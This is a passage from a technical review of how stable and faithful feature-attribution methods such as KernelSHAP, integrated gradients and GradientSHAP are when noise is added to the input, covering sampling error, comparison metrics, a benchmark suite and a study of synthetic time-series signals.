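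Lin and colleagues first checked the limit on a logistic regression model with four features. They added Gaussian noise of fixed total size to 50 test samples, and the Shapley values always changed by less than the limit. When they multiplied the model's coefficients by a constant, the largest observed change grew in proportion, as the theory predicts. With two perfectly correlated features, the limit for the last kind of removal was infinite, but the observed changes were moderate.

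They then trained networks on wine measurements and three image datasets. Stronger weight decay, which tends to reduce $L$, made Shapley values more stable at every noise size. It had little effect on accuracy, except that the strongest settings made a large network less accurate on photographs.

The limit is very loose for long signals. In a linear model with 2,000 equally weighted readings, it is 4,000 times the actual change. It also applies only to exact Shapley values, so it does not account for sampling error. Without input noise the limit is zero, but two runs of KernelSHAP can still give different values.

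The same paper also limits how much Shapley values can change when one model replaces another, which matters in a retrained-model test. The change is at most $2\sqrt{n}$ times the largest difference between the two models' outputs. With a baseline, this largest difference covers inputs that mix real and baseline values and never occur in real data. Lin and colleagues built two models that each relied on a different one of two identical features. The models agreed on all real data, but their baseline Shapley values differed widely. Two networks trained at different noise levels could likewise classify real traces the same way and still receive different scores.

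Lin and colleagues also found evidence that stability isn't a reliable sign of quality. They replaced a wine-quality network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. After the last layer was replaced, the Shapley values had almost no correlation with the original scores, but the correlation for integrated gradients was still about 0.5. Some of the agreement between clean and noisy integrated-gradients scores may therefore come from the shared input rather than from what the network has learned.

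### How large the sampling error is

The ReLU unit from the DeepLIFT example, $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ with input $(1, 0.2)$ and a baseline of zero, shows how sampling error arises. Only the last sixth of the path has a nonzero gradient, so a GradientSHAP draw gives $x_1$ a score of 1 with probability one sixth and 0 otherwise. In Shapley sampling, whichever feature comes last receives the whole output of 0.2. With Captum's default settings, the scores for $x_1$ have these errors:

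| Method | Exact target | Default samples | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradientSHAP | 0.167 | 5 draws | 0.167 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.1 | 25 coalitions | 0.021 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.1 | 25 orders | 0.020 |

The GradientSHAP error is as large as the score, and in 40% of runs all five draws fall outside the active part of the path, so both features get zero. Raising $x_1$ by 10% would change its exact score by only 0.087, which could easily go unnoticed in a comparison of two default runs. Integrated gradients with five evenly spaced points would be slightly wrong but would give 0.2 every time.

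Random baselines add error to GradientSHAP, as they do to DeepSHAP. In the earlier linear example, using 100 baselines caused as much error as input noise at 20 dB. Using Captum's five draws would cause as much error as input noise at 7 dB, so in a test at 10 dB the baselines would cause more error than the input noise.

For all three methods, the error falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. At 20 dB, reducing the baseline error to a tenth of the input noise would take 10,000 samples.

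Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, proved this rate for a modified version of KernelSHAP that is unbiased, meaning its errors average to zero over many runs. They could not prove it for the original, but its variance followed the same pattern in their experiments. Over 250 runs on census data, the original had almost no bias and much less variance than the modified version, so they recommend the original. According to *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026), it remains unknown whether the original is strictly unbiased.

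Covert and Lee also give a stopping rule. KernelSHAP estimates the standard deviation of each score as it runs, and stops when the largest is below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. The same estimate can be used to predict how many coalitions a run will need. If the largest standard deviation is 5% of the gap after 1,000 coalitions, reaching 1% will take about 25,000. Features whose scores differ by less than 1% of the gap could still swap ranks between runs.

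### Default settings and cost

The three methods use very different amounts of computation by default. Take a recording with 4 channels of 500 steps, which has 2,000 readings and therefore 2,000 features:

| Method and software | What determines the cost | Default number of model calls |
|---|---|---|
| GradientSHAP, Captum | Number of draws | 5, each with a backward pass |
| KernelSHAP, Captum | Number of coalitions | 25 |
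| KernelSHAP, SHAP library | Coalitions × background traces | 6,048 per background trace |
| Shapley value sampling, Captum | Features × orders | 50,000 |

For KernelSHAP, the SHAP and Alibi libraries both set the default number of samples to twice the number of features plus 2,048. Captum's code uses a default of 25 regardless of the number of features, although its documentation lists 50 in one place.

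Comparing the methods at default settings therefore partly compares their sample budgets. In Captum, Shapley sampling makes 2,000 times as many model calls as KernelSHAP for this recording, so if it proves more stable, the extra calls may be the reason.

With the same number of model calls, KernelSHAP has an advantage over Shapley sampling. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) notes that in KernelSHAP, the model's output for each coalition helps to estimate every feature's score. In Shapley sampling, each output helps to estimate at most two scores, those of the features switched on just before and just after it. Consistent with this, Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needed fewer model calls for similar accuracy, but this requires enough coalitions to fit the regression.

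### Why long signals are hard for KernelSHAP

The regression for this recording has 2,000 unknown scores. Captum's 25 default samples include the empty and full coalitions, which leaves 23 random ones. Infinitely many sets of scores then fit the outputs exactly, and the result depends on which set the software returns. Commonly, this is the set with the smallest sum of squares.

With that convention, the scores would be almost arbitrary even for a linear model and a clean trace. The 23 random coalitions determine only 23 of the 1,999 independent differences among the scores, or about 1.2%. Estimated scores would have a correlation of about 0.11 with the true scores and about 0.01 with scores from a second run. A noise test would therefore show almost no agreement at any noise level, even zero. This could be one reason KernelSHAP came last when Wei and colleagues tested the six methods at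 20, 15 and 10 dB.

With a fixed random seed, the clean and noisy runs would use the same 23 coalitions and could agree well, but both would still highlight nearly arbitrary readings.

The SHAP library's default of 6,048 coalitions gives about three per unknown, which is enough for a linear model but leaves little averaging for a network with strong interactions. Lin and colleagues used 10,000 coalitions for images of handwritten digits divided into 49 patches, or about 200 per unknown. The SHAP library can also apply a penalty that selects a subset of features and sets the other scores to zero. Input noise could then move a reading in or out of the subset and make a small change look like a large one.

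### Pairing coalitions

The simplest way to reduce KernelSHAP's sampling error is to evaluate every coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the other features. Each feature is then present in exactly half of the samples.

The earlier function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with input $(1, 3)$ and a baseline of zero, shows the benefit. If KernelSHAP draws only the coalition $\{x_1\}$, whose output is 0, the regression gives $x_1$ a score of 0 and $x_2$ a score of 1. Adding the complement $\{x_2\}$ gives each feature ½, the exact Shapley value.

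Covert and Lee counted how many samples each version of KernelSHAP needed to reach the same accuracy on four datasets. The figures are multiples of the number that the fastest version needed:

| Version | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 381 | 176 | 17,437 | 90 |
| Unbiased, paired | 129 | 91 | 422 | 40 |
| Original | 12.7 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 2.5 |
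| Original, paired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Pairing made the original method nine times faster on average. The speedup was smallest on the breast cancer data, where the model was a logistic regression on 100 genes, so the average may not hold for signals with thousands of readings.

Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, explain why pairing works so well. They added terms for interactions between features to KernelSHAP's linear formula, and proved that paired KernelSHAP gives exactly the same scores as a formula with a term for every pair of features. Pairing therefore avoids the need to fit those terms explicitly, which for 2,000 readings would involve about two million unknowns and require even more coalitions.

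*Adalina* (2026) derives the exact condition under which pairing reduces the error for a related family of methods, and finds that pairing can increase the error when the condition fails.

### Choosing coalitions better

Other improvements change which coalitions KernelSHAP draws. By default, it draws very small and very large coalitions more often. With 2,000 features, about 12% of the draws contain either one feature or all but one. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) reduces this share to 0.1% by choosing the coalition size uniformly and then picking a random coalition of that size. The regression corrects for the different sampling probabilities, so it still estimates the same Shapley values.

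The Leverage SHAP method had about half the error of the SHAP library's KernelSHAP, which already uses pairing. The number of model calls it needs for a nearly optimal fit provably grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The reduction in error was greatest when there were many features relative to the number of samples, as with long signals, and when the coalition outputs were noisy. That noise comes from averaging over a limited number of random baselines, so the result does not show that Leverage SHAP is more robust to noise in the input.

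Another option is to avoid drawing the same coalition twice. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement* (2026) develops a way to do this and to estimate the remaining variance, which reaches zero once the method has evaluated every coalition. No method can come close to evaluating every coalition of 2,000 readings, so avoiding repeats matters mainly when there are few features.

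Some recent methods replace the linear formula with decision trees. Fumagalli and colleagues report that one of them, ProxySPEX, beats KernelSHAP when the number of samples is less than five times the number of features. For 2,000 readings, that means fewer than 10,000 samples, which includes the SHAP library's default.

### Grouping time steps

Treating each segment of the signal as one feature reduces the number of unknowns. Captum recommends using a small number of groups for KernelSHAP, and both KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling accept a mask that assigns each reading to a group. Dividing the 4 channels of 500 steps into segments of 100 steps leaves 20 features, so Shapley sampling needs 500 model calls instead of 50,000. Captum's default of 25 coalitions is just enough to determine 20 scores in a linear model, but segments of 50 steps would give 40 features, and the regression would again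 have no unique solution.

With 11 or fewer segments, there are at most 2,048 coalitions, which is within the SHAP library's default budget, so the library can evaluate all of them and avoid sampling error. Captum still draws coalitions at random, so its scores can vary between runs.

Grouping readings into segments also makes the mixed inputs more realistic. If KernelSHAP sets a random half of the individual readings to zero, the result is a half-sized copy of the trace plus an error of equal power, which is a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB. Even when the original trace is clean, the model then classifies inputs far more distorted than those in a 10 dB noise test. Replacing whole segments preserves the shape of the remaining heartbeats but can create sudden steps at the segment boundaries.

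The drawback is that a segment's score doesn't show which reading within it mattered, and credit for an event that crosses a boundary is split between segments. In nonlinear models, grouping can also change the total credit. For the product of three features that all equal 1, with a baseline of zero, each feature has a Shapley value of ⅓. If the first two form a group, the group gets ½ instead of the ⅔ they would get separately.

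Captum copies a segment's score to every reading in it. Summing the returned values for a 100-step segment would therefore count its score 100 times, and ranking individual readings within the segment would be meaningless.

Segment scores, like summed integrated-gradients scores, are also less sensitive to white noise than scores for single readings. Comparing KernelSHAP on segments with integrated gradients on single readings would therefore favour KernelSHAP, unless the researcher first sums the signed integrated-gradients scores within each segment.

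*DynSHAP* (Anokhina, Jürß and Liò, 2026) applies grouping to medical records with irregular measurements, following earlier methods such as TimeSHAP and WindowSHAP, which group time steps into windows. It divides time into bins, averages each measurement within a bin and treats each combination of bin and measurement as one feature. On synthetic data, its KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling versions had almost identical errors, 0.0064 and 0.0065 for one survival model and 0.0135 and 0.0134 for another.

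A third version fills in missing values from a patient's earlier measurements instead of from other patients. It halved the error for the first model, to 0.0032, but doubled it for the second, to 0.0273. In this experiment, the method of replacing missing features mattered much more than the choice between KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling.

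## Measuring whether the same inputs stay important

To decide whether noise has changed an explanation, researchers need to measure how similar the clean and noisy attributions are, and they have many measures to choose from. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations computationally and sorted their measures into 41 groups. The choice matters because two common measures can give opposite results for the same pair of attributions.

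### Overlap and rank correlation

Top-k overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-scored inputs that two attributions have in common. Jaccard overlap divides the number of shared inputs by the number that appear in either top $k$. If the two lists share $m$ inputs,

$$\text{top-}k\text{ overlap} = \frac{m}{k}, \qquad \text{Jaccard overlap} = \frac{m}{2k - m}$$

Sharing half of the top inputs therefore gives a Jaccard overlap of only one third.

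Rank correlation uses the whole ordering. With no ties, Spearman's version is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$. It is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Kendall's version compares pairs of features. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) defines it as the share of pairs that keep their order, which is about 0.5 for unrelated rankings. Other authors rescale it to run from −1 to 1.

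The next table has two examples with ten features each. Several of the highest scores are close together in one, and the lowest scores are close together in the other.

| Feature | Close at the top: clean | Close at the top: noisy | Close at the bottom: clean | Close at the bottom: noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| B | 6.3 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| C | 6.2 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
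| D | 6.1 | 6.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| E | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| F | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| G | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| H | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| I | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| J | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The measures give these results:

| Measure | Close at the top | Close at the bottom | Expected for unrelated rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-3 overlap | 0.33 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Top-3 Jaccard overlap | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
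| Spearman correlation | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Share of pairs in the same order | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.40 | 1.06 | Depends on the scores |

When the top scores are close, tiny changes replace two of the top three features, and the overlap is hardly better than chance. The rank correlation stays at 0.90 because the other features keep their ranks. When the bottom scores are close, the top three don't change, but the seven unimportant features reverse their order, which lowers the rank correlation to 0.32. A long ECG trace may have thousands of readings with scores near zero, so a low rank correlation could mostly reflect the order of unimportant readings.

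### Overlap expected by chance

Two unrelated rankings of $n$ inputs share a fraction $k/n$ of their top $k$ on average. For the top 100 of 5,000 ECG readings, that is 2%. For the top 2,500 it is 50%, so an overlap of 55% would be impressive in one case and almost meaningless in the other. Dividing the excess over chance by the largest possible excess makes them comparable:

$$\frac{\text{overlap} - k/n}{1 - k/n}$$

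This gives 0.54 for the top 100 and 0.10 for the top 2,500. Individual results also vary a lot when there are few features. Two random rankings of ten features share at least one top-three feature 71% of the time.

Unrelated rankings are a weak baseline, however. Lin and colleagues' test with a randomised network suggested that attributions can agree simply because they share an input. A stricter comparison would use attributions from such a network for the same clean and noisy traces.

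Overlap can also be too strict. If the ten highest scores belong to isolated ECG readings and each moves to the next reading, 2 milliseconds later, the overlap falls from 1 to 0. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* that top-k overlap falls so sharply after such small shifts that random noise looks like a strong attack on the explanation. Comparing scores for segments instead of single readings reduces the problem.

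The choice of $k$ also affects what top-$k$ overlap measures. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran each explanation method 50 times on the same input and looked for the longest list of top features whose scores stayed clearly separated. In simulations, this list got shorter as they added features without widening the range of scores. If only the first four features are clearly separated on a clean trace, a top-20 overlap will partly measure the method's randomness.

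Rank-biased overlap avoids a single cut-off by averaging the overlap between two rankings at every depth, with less weight for greater depths. *Assessing the Noise Robustness of Class Activation Maps* (Sarkar, Bora and colleagues, 2025) uses a setting that gives the first ten ranks of a long list about 86% of the weight.

### Distances and sensitivity

The Euclidean distance between two attributions is the square root of the summed squared differences between their scores. It depends on the units of the output, so explaining a probability in percent gives distances 100 times larger than explaining it as a fraction. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that this makes it hard to compare methods whose scores have different ranges.

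Converting a distance to a fixed scale doesn't remove its dependence on the size of the scores. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) defines a reliability index as $1/(1 + \Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average difference between the original attribution and attributions after small changes. With Euclidean distance, the example with close top scores gets 0.71. Multiplying all its scores by ten lowers the index to 0.20, although the inputs' relative importance is the same. Cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two attributions, is unaffected by such rescaling. But it is above 0.99 in both ten-feature examples, so it doesn't reveal the change in the top three.

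Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define maximum sensitivity as the largest distance that any sufficiently small change in the input can cause:

$$\max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert \le r} \lVert a(x') - a(x) \rVert$$

Software can't check every possible change, so the version in *DocXEval* (2026) draws $N$ random perturbations and takes the largest distance. A variant called average sensitivity takes the mean instead. The largest distance found can underestimate the true maximum but never exceed it, and it tends to rise with $N$, so results from 10 and 1,000 draws aren't comparable. Average sensitivity better suits a test at a set signal-to-noise ratio, which concerns typical noise rather than the worst case.

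Relative input stability is an attempt to solve the problem of units. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, divide the relative change in the attribution by the relative change in the input:

$$\max_{x'} \frac{\left\lVert \dfrac{a(x) - a(x')}{a(x)} \right\rVert}{\max\left(\left\lVert \dfrac{x - x'}{x} \right\rVert,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

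The inner divisions are done separately for each feature, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero in the outer ratio. Higher values mean less stability. A related measure, relative output stability, divides by the change in the model's raw outputs instead.

Relative changes have no units, but they give great weight to scores near zero. The numerator is about 0.07 for the example with close top scores and 6.5 for the one with close bottom scores, mainly because feature J rises from 0.1 to 0.7 in the second example. For the same relative change in the input, the attribution that kept its top three features would count as about 100 times less stable than the one that lost two of them. The denominator also gives great weight to values near zero, which is a problem for ECG traces because many of their readings are close to zero.

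### When the attribution should change

A method that returned the same scores for every input and model would have perfect overlap, perfect rank correlation and zero sensitivity. Yeh and colleagues point out that such an explanation is optimal for sensitivity but vacuous. Stability is therefore useful only alongside evidence that the attribution depends on the model.

Stability can be a fault if noise changes the model's output, as in the earlier linear model example. If the predicted class changes, the new class may depend on different inputs. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* warns that a strict limit on sensitivity suppresses the response to small changes that alter the prediction.

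Sarkar and colleagues try to reward attributions that stay similar under noise when the predicted class stays the same and change when the class changes. They rank image regions before and after adding noise, compare the rankings using rank-biased overlap, and multiply two factors. "Consistency" is the median overlap among images whose predicted class stays the same. "Responsiveness" measures how well the overlap distinguishes those images from images whose class changes, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. However, a constant attribution gets $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, which is higher than the 0.48 for a method with a consistency of 0.6 and a responsiveness of 0.8. The two factors therefore need to be reported separately.

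A simpler solution is to compare attributions only when the noise doesn't change the prediction. Agarwal and colleagues' definition already includes this condition, but it can exclude a large share of the data. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) added faint noise to copies of an image. With uniform noise between −0.05 and 0.05, the network misclassified about half the copies, and widening the range to ±0.06 raised this to 85%. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.04, it classified only about 25 of 1,000 copies correctly.

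### The Feature Attribution Stability Suite

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, build a benchmark around this filter. They show a network an image and an altered copy, and compare the attributions only if the network's top class is the same for both. They also report the share of images that pass. For each remaining pair, they average three measures:

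- **Structural similarity** applies to the two maps after rescaling each to run from 0 to 1.
- **Spearman correlation** compares the order of all 150,528 values in a map, one for each colour channel of each pixel. They rescale it as $(\rho + 1)/2$, so unrelated rankings get 0.5.
- **Jaccard overlap** compares the 100 highest values, or the top 0.07%.

The benchmark covers integrated gradients, GradientSHAP, Grad-CAM and LIME. Grad-CAM scores a coarse grid of image regions, and LIME fits a simple model to the outputs for altered copies of the image. The networks are ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ConvNeXt-Tiny and the transformer ViT-B/16, and the roughly 70,000 images come from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The benchmark's own alterations are rotation, shifting, brightening, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 on a pixel scale from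 0 to 1. If pixel values were spread evenly over that range, this noise would give a signal-to-noise ratio of about 6 dB.

The supplement to the *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* gives these combined scores for Gaussian noise:

| Dataset | Network | Predictions unchanged | Integrated gradients | GradientSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 70.1% | 0.642 | 0.572 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet-121 | 70.5% | 0.642 | 0.572 |
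| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 71.3% | 0.613 | 0.568 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 73.0% | 0.768 | 0.626 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 26.9% | 0.381 | 0.393 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 12.1% | 0.380 | 0.384 |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 11.6% | 0.439 | 0.441 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B/16 | 29.2% | 0.470 | 0.463 |
| COCO | ResNet-50 | 74.3% | 0.606 | 0.533 |
| COCO | DenseNet-121 | 90.6% | 0.585 | 0.519 |
| COCO | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 62.8% | 0.597 | 0.568 |
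| COCO | ViT-B/16 | 76.7% | 0.755 | 0.647 |

Integrated gradients was more stable than GradientSHAP on average, by about 0.08 on ImageNet and about 0.07 on COCO, but the two were equally stable on CIFAR-10. GradientSHAP's random sampling may explain part of the gap.

A combined score is a poor measure of whether the same pixels stay most important. The rescaled rank correlation alone adds 0.17 to the score even when the rankings are unrelated. A score of 0.642 could come from near-perfect agreement on broad patterns and order with almost no overlap in the top 100 pixels. Only the integrated-gradients scores for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and COCO are high enough to rule out so little overlap. Even if the other two measures were perfect, a score of 0.768 would require an average Jaccard overlap of at least 0.30.

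The separate measures, which Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar average over all five alterations, suggest that top-pixel agreement is usually poor. On ImageNet, integrated gradients had a structural similarity of 0.706, but its rescaled rank correlation of 0.603 corresponds to an ordinary rank correlation of only about 0.21. Its Jaccard overlap of 0.060 means that roughly 11 of the top 100 values stayed in the top 100. For GradientSHAP, the ordinary rank correlation was about 0.14 and roughly 7 of the top 100 values stayed. Fewer than 0.1 values would stay by chance on average, so the agreement is real but small.

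These averages also include rotated and shifted images, where the comparison is questionable because the benchmark compares maps position by position. An attribution that correctly moved with an object would count as unstable. Gaussian noise doesn't move anything, so this problem doesn't affect its scores.

All the figures are best treated as rough. In the main paper, an average of 34.5% of predictions stayed the same under Gaussian noise, but the figures in the supplement average 56%. Integrated gradients on ImageNet averages 0.457 in the main paper and 0.53 in the supplement. The supplement also reports that fewer than 0.1% of ImageNet predictions stayed the same after a 20-pixel shift, which is hard to believe for these networks and may indicate a coding error. For CIFAR-10, the networks still chose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and for COCO, the researchers replaced the final layer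 without fine-tuning the networks on the dataset. The ImageNet results are therefore the most relevant to a trained classifier under noise.

The filter keeps a pair even if the network's confidence falls from 95% to 40%, as long as the top class stays the same, and completeness would then require very different scores. It also selects the images that a network handles well. DenseNet-121 kept 12% of its CIFAR-10 predictions and ViT-B/16 kept 29%, so their scores describe different sets of images. It would be fairer to compare networks or noise levels only on the images that pass the filter in every condition.

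### Whether the selected inputs matter to the model

An attribution method could highlight the same wrong readings every time. Faithfulness measures test whether the highlighted inputs affect the model's output. A researcher might replace the highest-scored readings of an ECG trace and record how far the output falls, as Wei and colleagues do to compute their score drop.

Yeh and colleagues propose a more general measure called infidelity. It compares the actual change in output after a random perturbation $I$ with the change that the attribution predicts:

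$$\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(I \cdot a - (f(x) - f(x - I))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

For the model $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2$ and independent input perturbations with mean 0 and variance 1, the attribution $(2, 1)$ predicts every change in the output exactly, so its infidelity is 0. An arbitrary constant attribution of $(1, 0)$ has an infidelity of 2. Both attributions are perfectly stable under input noise, even though $(1, 0)$ does not describe the model.

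The choice of perturbation can partly determine which attribution method scores best on infidelity. Yeh and colleagues prove that tiny changes to single features favour the plain gradient. Removing random coalitions of features with KernelSHAP's weights favours Shapley values, once the attribution is multiplied by the input. Any method that satisfies completeness gets a perfect score when the perturbation moves the whole input to a single baseline.

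Corrupting inputs can also give misleading results by creating data unlike anything the model saw in training. Kiourti and colleagues test faithfulness on handwritten digits by setting a random half of the 784 pixels to black. A network trained on intact digits may respond unpredictably to such images, so its output could fall because the input is unfamiliar as well as because important pixels are missing. Flattening a heartbeat's spike in an ECG trace creates the same sudden steps as replacing segments in KernelSHAP, and in a noisy trace the flat stretch also lacks the noise present everywhere else.

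Retraining the model on corrupted data avoids this problem but, as Wei and colleagues object, it evaluates a different model. Without retraining, a researcher can corrupt random stretches of the same length and check whether corrupting the highlighted ones causes a larger fall. Trying several replacements, such as a flat line, noise at the trace's own level and a stretch from another recording, would show how much the result depends on the choice of replacement.

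Another approach keeps the selected inputs and changes the rest. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) defines stability as the probability that a prediction stays the same when a few more features are added to the selected set. In one example, LIME and SHAP selected largely overlapping features, but the stability of the two selections differed greatly. So even when a clean and a noisy attribution select mostly the same features, the two selections may not support the prediction equally well.

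Researchers disagree about whether stability and faithfulness conflict. Yeh and colleagues found that moderate smoothing, like SmoothGrad's, improved both in most cases. In Kiourti and colleagues' tests, SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but the least faithful, while integrated gradients was less stable and more faithful. Part of the disagreement may come from the measures used. Kiourti and colleagues compare summed scores with the fall in output after removing pixels, which suits integrated gradients because its scores are contributions to the output. SmoothGrad's scores are sensitivities, and Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing methods only with others of the same type.

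### Tests of the stability measures

In *Meta-evaluating stability measures*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) tested maximum and average sensitivity on cases where they knew what the result should be. They first used a decision tree, whose exact explanation they could calculate. Both measures gave 0, as they should for a perfectly stable explanation. They then replaced the explanations with Gaussian noise and the predictions with random numbers. The measures gave 0.011 and 0.010, which would mean almost perfect stability, and the researchers concluded that both are unreliable.

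This result is difficult to interpret. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues expected a value of 1 for random explanations, but sensitivity has no upper limit. Two independent random explanations of a 100-pixel image would typically be about 14 apart, so a distance of 0.01 doesn't follow from the definition. Rescaling in the software or reusing the same random explanation could have caused it. The experiment supports checking an implementation with random attributions more than it supports abandoning the measures.

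Kiourti and colleagues tested whether sensitivity reflects the attribution method or the network. They trained one accurate and one inaccurate network on each of three image datasets and ranked the methods by stability on both. On CIFAR-10, integrated gradients was the least stable method for the accurate network but the fourth most stable for the inaccurate one. Their proposed measure compares an image only with similar images that get nearly the same raw output for the predicted class, and it ranked the methods identically for both networks.

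An identical ranking doesn't prove that the new measure is right. The measure uses Euclidean distance, so methods with small scores could appear stable on every network. The researchers also allowed the raw output to differ by up to 5, which can change the odds between two classes by a factor of about 150.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023) compared sensitivity with equivariance, which is high when an attribution transforms in the same way as its input. For example, when a signal is shifted in time, its attribution should shift with it. Explanations with higher sensitivity tended to have lower equivariance, but the relationship was too weak for one measure to replace the other.

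## A test of six methods at 20, 15 and 10 dB

In July 2024, Wei and colleagues compared all six methods on synthetic signals with Gaussian noise at 20, 15 and 10 dB. They trained new networks at each noise level and tested whether those networks relied on the highest-scoring readings. The study therefore tests faithfulness in retrained models and doesn't compare the attribution for a clean trace with the attribution for a noisy copy. The researchers call a method "robust" if it finds the important readings in nearly every sample, whether or not its scores stay the same under noise.

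### The task and the networks

The dataset and most of the evaluation come from *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2023), which shares two authors with the 2024 paper. In the 2024 version, each sample has four channels of 500 steps, or 2,000 readings. Each channel contains a slow sine wave with a frequency between 2 and 5. Two faster bursts of 100 steps, with frequencies between 10 and 50, are added to these waves at random positions.

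A sample belongs to class 1 if the frequencies of its two bursts add up to at least 60, and to class 0 otherwise. For example, bursts at 20 and 45 give class 1, while bursts at 20 and 35 give class 0. A network usually needs both bursts to classify a sample, although they cover only about a tenth of the readings.

Turbé and colleagues used six channels and often added square waves, in the same frequency range as the bursts, to the four channels without a burst. The 2024 description doesn't mention such distractors, so the newer task may be easier.

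The noise may also have been weaker relative to the bursts than the stated signal-to-noise ratios. In the 2023 dataset, the slow wave has an amplitude of 0.5. If the bursts have an amplitude of 1 and the 2024 dataset kept both amplitudes, a channel with one burst has a total power of 0.225. Noise at 10 dB then has a standard deviation of 0.15, and the signal-to-noise ratio for the burst alone is about 13.5 dB.

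Wei and colleagues trained three types of network:

- A convolutional network (CNN) with three layers, which slides short filters along the signal.
- A bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) with three recurrent layers, which processes the signal forwards and backwards.
- A Transformer with two convolutional layers followed by three attention layers.

On clean data, the Transformer classified 92% of the 1,500 test samples correctly. The researchers don't give the accuracy of the networks trained on noisy data. If a network learned the task less well at 10 dB, its attributions could scatter because the network itself no longer relied on the bursts.

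They repeated each experiment five times, which gives only a rough estimate of the variation. They also don't say whether a repetition meant training a new network, drawing new noise or only rerunning the attribution.

### Measuring the score drop

To score an attribution method, the researchers:

1. Compute the attribution for a test sample and keep only the positive scores.
2. Rank the readings by these scores.
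3. Replace the top $k$% of the positively scored readings with random values from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
4. Run the same trained network on the altered sample and compute the score drop.
5. Repeat this for $k$ = 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95, and then for 100.
6. Do the same starting from the bottom of the ranking.

If $S$ is the probability that the network gives to the class it originally predicted, the score drop is

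$$\tilde S = \frac{S(\text{original}) - S(\text{altered})}{S(\text{original})}$$

For example, a fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.27 is a score drop of 0.7. With a good attribution, replacing the top readings causes large drops and replacing the bottom ones causes small drops.

Methods differ in how many readings they score positively, so the top 5% of those can mean 50 readings for one method and 20 for another. The researchers therefore plot the average score drop against the share of all readings replaced and compute the area under the curve. They extend the curve to 100% of readings at its final height, which favours methods that achieve a large drop with few readings.

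Suppose the drop rises steadily to 0.9 and then stays there. The area is 0.81 if the drop reaches 0.9 when 20% of the readings have been replaced, and 0.63 if it gets there at 60%.

The other metric, F1, combines the area for the top readings, $A_{\text{top}}$, with the area for the bottom readings, $A_{\text{bottom}}$:

$$F1 = \frac{A_{\text{top}}\,(1 - A_{\text{bottom}})}{A_{\text{top}} + (1 - A_{\text{bottom}})}$$

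Both papers call this a harmonic mean, but it lacks the usual factor of 2, so its maximum is 0.5. The missing factor doesn't change how the methods rank.

The score drop depends on the network's confidence as well as on the attribution. If replacing the important readings lowers the probability to 0.5, the drop is 49% for a network that started at 0.98 but 29% for one that started at 0.7. Noisy training data could make a network less confident and so reduce the drop for every method, even if the attributions were just as good.

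In a related test on clean data, Wei and colleagues trained a Transformer to output probabilities that reflected how far the sum of the frequencies was from 60. For example, a sum of 40 should give class 0 a probability of 0.75. The score drops became more consistent across samples, but the methods' relative performance changed little.

### Training networks on replaced values

Turbé and colleagues deal with unfamiliar inputs during the original training. For each batch of training samples, they replace a random share of the readings, between 0 and 80%, with the same kind of Gaussian values that they later use in the evaluation. They replace blocks of 1 to 7 consecutive steps because high scores typically came in runs of about this length. Since the network has been trained on such values, they can evaluate it without retraining.

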